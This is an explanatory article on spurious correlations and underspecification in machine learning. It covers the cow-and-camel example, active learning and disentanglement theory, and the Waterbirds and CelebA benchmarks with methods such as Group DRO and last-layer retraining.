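# Using designed distribution shifts to separate concepts that coincide in training

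## What it means for two concepts to coincide in training

In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until it reproduces the labels on a set of examples. The labels are supposed to convey one concept, but they often fit several equally well, because properties that are distinct in the world happen to occur together in the examples. Researchers try to separate these properties by building new inputs that have some of them but not others.

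The usual example is an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier labels every photograph correctly. It may have learned to distinguish the animals or only the grass and sand, and its score would be the same either way. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this version. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version with an important difference, in which only most of the cows were in pasture and most of the camels in the desert.

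Real systems fail this way too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a photograph taken in an Alpine pasture, but for one taken on a beach, its top five tags included water and seashore and not cow. They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19% of the pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41% from new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new sites was still more than twice as high, so the surrounding scenery is probably not the whole explanation, and lighting also differs between sites.

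### The tank detector

A more famous example, which never happened as far as anyone can establish, is about an army that trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network classifies the original photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. The photographer had shot the tanks on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect the weather rather than the tanks.

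*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which differ on the decade, the army, the terrain and even which set of pictures had the clouds. The story reached its familiar printed form in 1992. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking, at a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, whether the network on show had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The story probably grew out of that question, and nobody seems to have found out the answer.

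The failure is easy to produce on purpose. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a post for the company Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and fine-tuned a modern image model on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on less biased ones. The post gives no technical details, and because the demonstration was designed to fail, it doesn't show how often such failures occur by accident.

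*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that they are uncommon in practice, since people often apply image networks to new settings with considerable success. Recent measurements support a middle position. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that ranged from fitting to incongruous. Across 35 vision models, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. When the researchers erased the object and left only the scene, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. These models rely mostly on the object and partly on the scene, so treating the choice as "animal or background" is a simplification.

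### The vocabulary

The *intended concept* is what the labelers had in mind, here the animal. A *candidate concept* is any rule or property that fits the training labels as well as the intended one. Background is a candidate, and so is coat colour if all the cows are black and white. A *distinguishing input* is one on which two candidates produce different labels.

| Photograph | Answer by animal | Answer by background | Present in training? |
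|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | yes |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | yes |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | no |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | no |

The correlation between two candidates is *complete* when they agree on every training example, as they do here. A *designed shift* is a set of inputs, such as the two lower rows, that someone has built so that candidates that agree on the training data disagree on these inputs. Inputs are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* otherwise.

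An input can distinguish two concepts without being a borderline case of either. A cow on a beach, for example, is clearly a cow and clearly not on grass. Suppose a classifier has learned to identify cows by the background, and a program sends the pictures it is least certain about to a person for labelling. Those pictures will show ground that is half green and half beige, and the person's labels may only refine the wrong rule. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call the underlying problem *inductive ambiguity*: the examples support more than one plausible idea of what the labels mean. The useful response is to notice the competing ideas and ask the person which one was meant.

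### Why held-out data cannot settle it

Before training a classifier, practitioners normally set aside a random part of the data and later measure accuracy on it. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the background instead of the cow, because the held-out cows stand on grass too.

Two classifiers that each err on at most a share ε of the source pictures can disagree on at most 2ε of them, because at least one classifier is wrong wherever they disagree. Two classifiers with 99% accuracy therefore differ on at most two source photographs in a hundred, but they may still differ on every photograph of a cow on a beach. Lee and colleagues group all functions with error below ε into one set and conclude that source data alone, held out or not, give insufficient reason to prefer one member to another. If the correlation is complete throughout the source,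 a million held-out photographs distinguish the two concepts no better than a hundred.

When the correlation is only partial, held-out data can separate the two concepts. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, a rule based only on the background scores 90% on that data, and a rule based only on the animal scores 100%. Arjovsky and colleagues also use variation between sources. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the link between cows and grass is unstable, and their method looks for a rule that doesn't rely on it. If the figure is 100% in both countries, the method has no variation to use.

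D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the tied case its common name, *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out performance. They contrast this with cases in which the unwanted cue improves the held-out score. For instance, doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so a network that uses the ink gains real information about the diagnosis, but it loses that information when it has to work without the doctor. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that uses the intended rule would score as well as one that uses the unwanted cue, but nothing guarantees that training will return it.

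D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of an infection. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives the same growth rate as β = 0.35 with D = 10. They show two such pairs that fit the early data identically but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure's starting point determines which pair it returns.

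Large networks behave similarly. The same researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies typically disagreed about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary pictures of the same classes. These results show that the training data did not fully determine how the networks would behave on unfamiliar images and that the random seed also had an effect, although the tests don't pit one named concept against another, as a picture of a cow on sand does.

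### How training picks one anyway

Ordinary training returns a single model without indicating that others would have fitted the data equally well. Which model it returns depends on the *inductive bias* of the learning method, its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces this tendency to the network's architecture, the optimiser, the scale of the initial weights and the rule for stopping, all of which engineers choose, often for convenience.

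In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each solve the task, since the moons were also smaller. The network learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over the picture, could not have learned that rule. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like position a *shortcut*, meaning that it does well on data from the training source and fails on data from elsewhere.

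Neural networks often learn the simplest concept that fits their training data, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with pictures made of two halves. One class joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, and the other joined a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the pictures reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed essentially nothing. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed pictures fixed this. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a later method under which networks generally do use the vehicle half.

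Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as compression. In their account a learner settles on the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. Suppose the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule, and the background rule wastes 0.1 bits more per photograph because a few cows do wander onto sand. The animal rule then becomes the cheaper one after 10,000 photographs. If the stray cows are rarer and the waste is only 0.01 bits, it takes 100,000. Under complete correlation the background rule wastes nothing extra, the gap of 1,000 bits never closes, and no quantity of further photographs from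 the same source will help. The formula describes an idealised learner, but when Marty and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits, the features the networks used changed with the amount of data much as the formula predicted.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine a classifier's internal computation as well as its outputs. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. We can treat this list as a point h in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have repeatedly found that some directions in this space correspond to properties a person would recognise.

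A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A linear probe computes a score w · h + b, where h is the activation vector and the direction w and offset b are learned from labeled examples. If those examples are photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, the labels match both the animal and the background, so the probe may learn to detect either or both.

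A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct each h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher then names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs all show cows in pasture, "cow" and "pasture" describe the feature equally well.

*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v to h, or removes the part of h along v, then runs the rest of the network and sees how the output changes.

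### Three questions about one classifier

These methods help answer three separate questions, though it is easy to assume they all measure the same thing.

A photograph of a cow on sand provides direct evidence about which rule the whole model follows, because the label is the model's own output. Most evidence in machine learning is of this kind, since a benchmark requires only inputs and outputs.

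The property a probe's score tracks can differ from the one the model uses to classify. The activations of a network that classifies by animal may well also contain information about the background, so a probe trained on the original photographs could track the grass. The mismatch can also run the other way. In one vision model, Bersch and colleagues found failures in which many patches of the picture pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong. An activation's location is also an unreliable guide to its content. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) finds that a network's representation of one part of an object carries information about other parts.

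An *internal concept* here is a direction, feature or component in a trained network that someone takes to stand for something, and its *referent* is the thing or property in the world that it stands for. A direction whose score rises for every cow in a test set might stand for cows, cow-shaped things, or whatever people tend to label "cow". Philosophers of language have long asked what would make one of these the right answer, and alignment researchers call a version of this question the pointers problem.

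Which concept a system has learned matters most when its designers want to use that concept as the system's goal. Nobody knows how to write a goal such as human welfare in code, but a capable AI system may already have learned an internal concept of it, which its designers might find and make the system's goal. Suppose they do this with "cow" and ask for more of it. The system will breed cattle if the concept refers to cows, but sow grass if it refers to pasture, and every photograph in the training set was compatible with both. An image tagger with the wrong concept will occasionally make a mistake, such as mislabeling a photograph of a cow on a beach. A system that acts on its concept also creates new situations, and the proposal works only if the concept still refers to the right thing in them.

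## What a shift can and cannot settle in theory

The training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, but no cows on sand or camels on grass. A rule that depends only on the animal and the ground can label each missing combination "cow" or "camel" and still score perfectly on the training set, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 candidate rules.

| Rule for answering "cow" | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
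|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal: it is a cow | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background: it stands on grass | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Both: it is a cow and stands on grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| Either: it is a cow or stands on grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |

One new photograph isn't enough, because of two rules that are easy to overlook, "both" and "either". If a person labels the cow on sand "cow", that eliminates "background" and "both" but leaves "either", and a classifier that follows "either" will mistake every camel on grass for a cow. The camel on grass, labelled "camel", eliminates that rule too. Such a classifier would get a perfect score on a test set made up only of cows in unusual places.

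The number of rules that fit the training data grows very fast with the number of attributes. If k yes-or-no attributes always agree in training, there are 2^k possible combinations, and training contains two of them (all yes and all no). Each of the other 2^k − 2 can take either label, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit. That is 4 rules for two attributes, 64 for three, 16,384 for four and over a billion for five.

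Each label on an unseen combination cuts the list of rules in half, so going from 16,384 rules to one takes 14 labels, one for each combination missing from training. Without some assumption about the rule, a labeled photograph of one combination is no evidence about the label of any other.

Suppose instead that the intended concept is a single attribute: the animal, the ground, the coat colour or the light. The correct labels for two photographs are then enough to identify it. The first photograph has the animal and ground that went with "cow" in training, but the coat and light that went with "camel". The second has the animal and coat of the "cow" pictures, but the ground and light of the "camel" pictures. Each of the four attributes predicts a different pair of labels. Without the assumption that the concept is a single attribute, 4,096 rules would still fit the training data and these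 two labels.

### What random labels miss

Outside constructed examples, the correlation is seldom complete, so labeling more ordinary photographs can separate the two rules, but it takes many labels if they rarely disagree. If the rules disagree on a share d of the inputs, the probability that m random inputs include no disagreement is (1 − d)^m. Keeping that probability to 5% takes about 3/d labels when d is small.

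| Share of inputs on which the rules disagree | Random labels needed for a 5% risk of missing it |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A designed shift changes d, the fraction of inputs on which the two rules disagree, without changing the rules. If one photograph in a thousand shows an animal on a mismatched background, separating "animal" from "background" takes about 3,000 labels on randomly chosen photographs. In a set designed so that half the photographs are mismatched, it takes five.

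But the calculation applies to one pair of rules at a time. A set made up entirely of cows on sand has d = 1 for "animal" against "background" but d = 0 for "animal" against "either", because "animal" and "either" differ only on camels on grass. Even a thousand such pictures would not help distinguish "animal" from "either".

### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

In *active learning*, an algorithm picks which inputs a person should label. It keeps track of the *version space*, all the rules under consideration that agree with every label so far. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) credits the idea to Mitchell in 1977 and adds a measure, the size of the smallest subset of a training set that gives the same version space. For the cows and camels, that subset has two examples, one cow on grass and one camel on sand.

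Choosing which points to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the standard example of finding a cut-off point on a line, where a binary search needs about 20 labels instead of the million needed when points are chosen at random.

Many practical systems use a cruder method. They fit one classifier and then request labels for the inputs nearest its boundary. Dasgupta shows how this can fail, using data in four clumps along a line, with 90% of the points in the outer two. The first random labels probably all come from the outer clumps, so the boundary lands in one of the inner clumps, and every later request falls there too. The algorithm never gets a label from the other inner clump and mislabels all of it. Its error stays at 5% however many labels it gets, although 2.5% was possible. A classifier that has learned the background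 and requests labels for inputs with half-green, half-beige ground can fail in much the same way.

An older algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner avoids this by working from the whole version space. Inputs arrive one at a time. If all the surviving rules give the same label, the algorithm fills that label in; otherwise it asks. The number of questions depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, which is

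θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P[DIS(B(r))] / r.

Here B(r) is the set of rules that disagree with the intended one on at most a share r of the inputs, DIS(B(r)) is the set of inputs on which at least two of those rules disagree, and P is the probability of drawing an input from that set. A small θ means that rules close to the intended one differ from it in roughly the same places, so each label we request tests many of them at once. If we request labels for randomly drawn inputs, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. With this algorithm, it grows roughly as θ times the logarithm of 1/ε, provided that some rule on the list makes no mistakes.

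*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines the coefficient on a finite data set, so it is easy to work out for the four rules. Suppose all four kinds of photograph are equally common and "animal" is the intended rule. "Both" and "either" each differ from it on a quarter of the photographs. For r = 1/4, B(r) contains these three rules, which give conflicting labels on half the photographs, so the ratio is 2. For r = 1/2, B(r) also contains "background", and the ratio falls to 1. So θ = 2, the same as for cut-offs on a line. The coefficient can be much larger. In a case from *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024), each of n rival rules differs from the intended one on a separate 1/n of the inputs. The coefficient is then n, and the learner has to label n points, one for each rival.

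P matters as much as the rules do. If the inputs come only from the original training source, the algorithm never makes a query, because the four rules agree on every photograph from that source.

### Halving a list of candidates

When a researcher can list the candidates, the ideal test is an input that half of them label "cow" and half label "camel". Each result then rules out half the list, so K candidates take about log2 K tests (10 for a thousand candidates, 20 for a million). No method can guarantee fewer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which always choosing the most even split comes within a constant factor of this number.

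Sometimes no question splits the candidate rules evenly. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* gives an example with m points on a circle and rules that divide the plane with a straight line. One rule labels every point negative, and m others each label a single point positive. Confirming the all-negative rule takes all m labels, in any order. A candidate that differs from the intended concept on only one rare kind of picture is as hard to catch. Still, if all K rules are equally likely to be the right one, choosing the most even split needs, on average, at most 4 ln K times as many labels as the best possible strategy.

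Wrong answers increase the number of questions needed. The simplest remedy Nowak considers is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The guarantee requires a number of repeats proportional to 1/(½ − α)², where α is the share of wrong answers, and its proof assumes that errors are independent. That assumption fails when a person sincerely mistakes a shaggy camel calf for a cow, because they will give the same wrong answer each time.

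Halving also assumes that the intended rule is on the list. If a researcher had thought only of "animal" and "background", the search would have ended after one label, for the cow on sand, and nobody would have photographed the camel on grass. I think this is the weakest point of the approach, because nothing in the arithmetic shows when a candidate is missing.

### Picking an input and building one

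An algorithm can only choose among the inputs it has. If no cow in its pool of unlabelled photographs stands on sand, it cannot request a label for one. It could instead construct the input and request its label, which learning theorists call a *membership query*. Dasgupta objects that constructed inputs can be "bewildering for a human to classify", and that their labels may reveal little about the source because the inputs don't come from it. The first objection is serious because a blurred blend of cow and camel separates many rules but has no correct label. The second matters less here because a distinguishing input often has to come from outside the source.

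In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) works out when a pool will do, for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Each input is a point with n coordinates and the boundary passes through the origin, so only the direction of a point matters. The pool has to meet two conditions:

- No flat surface through the origin holds a positive share of the data.
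- Every range of directions, or its mirror image, has some chance of turning up.

A learner that picks from such a pool needs nearly as few labels as one that builds its own inputs. If either condition fails, in some cases the pool learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reach error ε, even with unlimited unlabelled data, while the learner that builds its own inputs needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 labels compared with 10.

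Complete correlation breaks both conditions. Suppose we score each photograph for how cow-like the animal is and how green the ground is, and the two scores always match. Every photograph then falls on one line through the origin.

With three or more coordinates, for any limit we set in advance on the size of the pool, some data source satisfies both conditions but still forces the learner to use about 1/ε labels. Constructing the rare photograph is often easier than waiting for it to turn up.

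Sharma also proves that the labelled inputs may come from a different source than the inputs on which we measure error. The labelled source must cover every direction, while the other only has to satisfy the first condition. For designed shifts, this is close to a guarantee that a rule learned from a labelled set built for coverage will work elsewhere. The result depends on the assumption that the intended rule is a flat boundary in the chosen coordinates.

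A learner could also decline to answer. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that may reject individual unfamiliar inputs, as long as they reject few from the training source. Such a classifier could leave the cow on sand unlabelled without settling which concept was meant. The paper shows that, without assumptions about the training data, learning even flat boundaries this way faces long-standing barriers to efficient computation. Membership queries avoid those barriers.

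### Candidates that no input separates

No method of choosing inputs can separate two candidate concepts that agree on every input anyone can collect or build. A photograph of a cow and a photograph of a perfect replica may match pixel for pixel, so no set of photographs can distinguish "cow" from "cow or perfect replica". Nelson Goodman's "grue", a colour term that means green until some future date and blue after it, is a philosophical version of this problem. Methods that train several models to disagree face the same limit because they need inputs on which the models can differ.

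Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot find the separate factors behind unlabeled pictures. Without such assumptions, a person therefore cannot skip the labels and simply name the factors an algorithm finds.

Two factors are enough to see why. Let a and b be independent quantities that each follow the standard bell curve, and define

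u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, because turning a round cloud of points by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape. An algorithm that describes the pictures by u and v fits them exactly as well as one that uses a and b, although u and v each mix the two real factors. The theorem extends this to any number of independent continuous factors, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that infinite data would not help. Breaking a correlation doesn't help either, since a and b are already uncorrelated.

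Real pictures may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify good models without labels.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

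Pairs of inputs can supply the missing information. Suppose two pictures differ only in a, which rises by 1. In the other description, u and v both rise by about 0.71. If we know that only one factor changed, we can reject u and v. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version in which the learner is given the number of factors that changed between the two pictures, but not which ones. The proof relies mainly on some factors staying fixed while others change. It also assumes unlimited data, independent factors, a smooth and reversible relation between factors and pictures, and enough variety in which factors stay fixed. Even under these assumptions, the factors are recovered in an unknown order, and each only up to some one-to-one transformation of its values, so a person still has to find out which one is the animal.

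The independence requirement is a problem for concepts that coincide. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) allows correlated factors but requires more information, such as pairs of examples known to share a particular factor. It also splits disentanglement into two properties. A model coordinate meant to represent size is *consistent* if size stays fixed whenever the coordinate does, and *restricted* if changing the coordinate changes only size. Neither property implies the other, since a coordinate can determine size and still alter colour whenever it changes.

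*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders trained on the differences in a language model's activations between paired sentences. Using two models, the researchers generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and made pairs of these concepts coincide more and more often. The method recovered the concepts about equally well at every level of correlation, including complete correlation, though far from perfectly. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no comparable guarantee. The researchers note that without assumptions one should not expect to separate completely correlated concepts, but that in theory a couple of examples that break the correlation can be enough.

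A different assumption concerns how the parts of an input combine. Suppose a score is the sum of a contribution from the animal and one from the ground. If a cow on grass scores 10, a camel on sand 2 and a camel on grass 5, then a cow on sand must score 10 + 2 − 5 = 7, even though nobody has measured one. Without the score for a camel on grass, a cow on sand could have any score. If the contributions add, we therefore need a photograph of only one of the two missing combinations.

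In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) extend this reasoning to more complicated combinations, such as one object partly hiding another. They trained networks to draw two simple shapes given each one's position, shape, size and colour. In training, one shape stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied. An ordinary network drew the training combinations well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect), but scored −0.50 across all combinations, which is worse than drawing the average picture every time. A network that drew each shape separately and then overlaid them by a fixed rule scored 0.96 on the training combinations and 0.95 across all combinations.

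That result depends mostly on the overlay rule, but the training data also have to vary enough. The second network's score across all combinations fell to 0.59 when the two shapes' settings stayed within a narrow band around equality. A wider band restored it to about 0.95. Complete correlation is a band of zero width, which the theorem excludes. The learner is also given the true description of each shape, so the result assumes that the factors have already been found, as *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) observes. Someone also has to know how the parts combine. This is roughly known for objects in a scene but, as Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge, not for language.

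## Test sets that break a known correlation

When the training data leave out some combinations of cue and label, researchers have to supply them. They identify an unwanted cue, such as the water behind a duck, and build a test set in which relying on that cue often gives the wrong answer. They can regroup existing data, edit inputs one at a time, or have a computer synthesise inputs on which two models disagree.

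### Regrouping existing data

The standard example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

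In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against a matching background. A data set's *spurious ratio* is the share of its examples on which an unwanted rule agrees with the intended one, so the ratio here is 0.95. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so the ratio is 0.5.

CelebA consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities, which the researchers only had to sort. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the unwanted cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that the training set is 44% women who aren't blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who aren't blond and 1% blond men. Gender therefore predicts hair color much less accurately than scenery predicts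 the type of bird in Waterbirds. A classifier that labeled every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. Gender is still informative, though, because about a quarter of the women are blond and only about 2% of the men are.

In MultiNLI, a model reads a pair of sentences and has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues sorted the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contains one of these words. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. Sagawa and colleagues also reshuffled the published data to put more pairs in the test set, so they could measure accuracy on the rare groups.

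*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, includes two more data sets. In one, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the unwanted cue is a mention of one of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The comments that mention each identity are split into a toxic and a non-toxic group. The resulting 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

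In Camelyon17, models classify whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from 10 slides at another hospital. The hospitals probably differ mostly in staining, but they differ in other ways too, and tumours are equally common in the training and test sets. The test therefore measures how well a model performs on slides from an unfamiliar hospital more than whether it relies on one specific cue. Models are scored by average accuracy.

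### Worst-group accuracy

The other four benchmarks report *worst-group accuracy*:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest value, over all groups g, of (correct answers in g) / (examples in g).

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ordinary network's accuracy on each Waterbirds group. The table compares the network with the "background", "both" and "either" rules from the cow-and-camel example, with waterbirds replacing cows and water replacing grass.

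| Group | Training pictures | Network | Background | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average, weighted by training share | | 97.3% | 95.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Worst group | | 72.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

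The network misclassifies more than a quarter of the mismatched birds, but they make up only 5% of the training set, so these errors lower its average accuracy by just 1.3 points. The "both" rule has a higher average accuracy than the network even though it misclassifies every waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy reveals the failures of all three rules because it gives a group of 56 pictures the same weight as a group of 3,498.

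A low score doesn't show which cue caused it, however. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues' ordinary model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, with 57.4% correct. Its accuracy was between 57% and 75% on every toxic group and between 75% and 96% on the non-toxic ones. The model seems to miss toxic comments in general, which are the rarer class. If the main problem were that mentions of an identity made harmless comments look toxic, we would expect its accuracy to be lowest on the non-toxic groups. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this benchmark as a method designed around the groups.

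### Training on the minority examples

The method designed around the groups is *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group DRO instead looks for model parameters θ that minimise

the largest value, over all groups g, of the average loss on g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of groups with high loss. It scales each model update by the weight of the example's group, so every training example needs a group label.

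Group DRO did little good at first, because large networks can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method works if something prevents a perfect fit, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training.

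*Just Train Twice*, or JTT, works without group labels on the training data. Liu and colleagues train a first network briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on a data set that repeats those examples many times (100 times for Waterbirds). A briefly trained network tends to learn the easy cue, so its mistakes include many of the examples that break the correlation. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the list and 1.2% of the training set.

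JTT still needs a validation set with group labels for choosing settings such as the length of the first round. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered the worst-group score on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is below the score from ordinary training. The validation set can be small, since the worst-group score was 86.9% with 119 labelled pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer, which chooses a label by weighing the features that the earlier layers produce. They fit the new layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. They argue that an ordinarily trained network has usually learned to recognize the bird as well as the scenery but gives the scenery too much weight. In their experiment, a network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group of the usual test set, but 93.7%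 when plain grey replaced the scenery.

That network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on simpler pictures without pretraining. The approach fails if the useful information never reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. They instead fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

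The early worst-group scores, from 2019 to 2022, were as follows.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

All three methods depend on examples that break the correlation. Suppose we remove the 240 mismatched birds from the Waterbirds training set and all mismatched birds from the validation set. Two of Group DRO's four groups are then empty, so it can't compute a loss for them. JTT's first network can label every picture correctly from the scenery, and any mistakes it makes may have nothing to do with mismatched birds.

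Last-layer retraining has the same problem, since its new layer can fit the remaining pictures using either the bird features or the scenery features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states that the method needs a small data set that the unwanted cue doesn't affect. Even if the network has learned both concepts, the people training it still have to provide evidence of which one they meant. Researchers have built completely correlated versions of these benchmarks to study that case.

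### Where the scores stand now

The best methods now get similar scores on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested *vision-language models*, which learn to match pictures with text. With one of these models, SigLIP 2, last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, and their own method reached 93.2%.

One method pastes a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, averages the network's representations of the resulting images, and trains the network to produce that average for any background. Its accuracy stays above 90% even when the Waterbirds training set contains no birds on mismatched backgrounds, because the random backgrounds supply the missing combinations. The method works only for cues that can be cut away from the object, which, as the paper acknowledges, excludes gender in CelebA.

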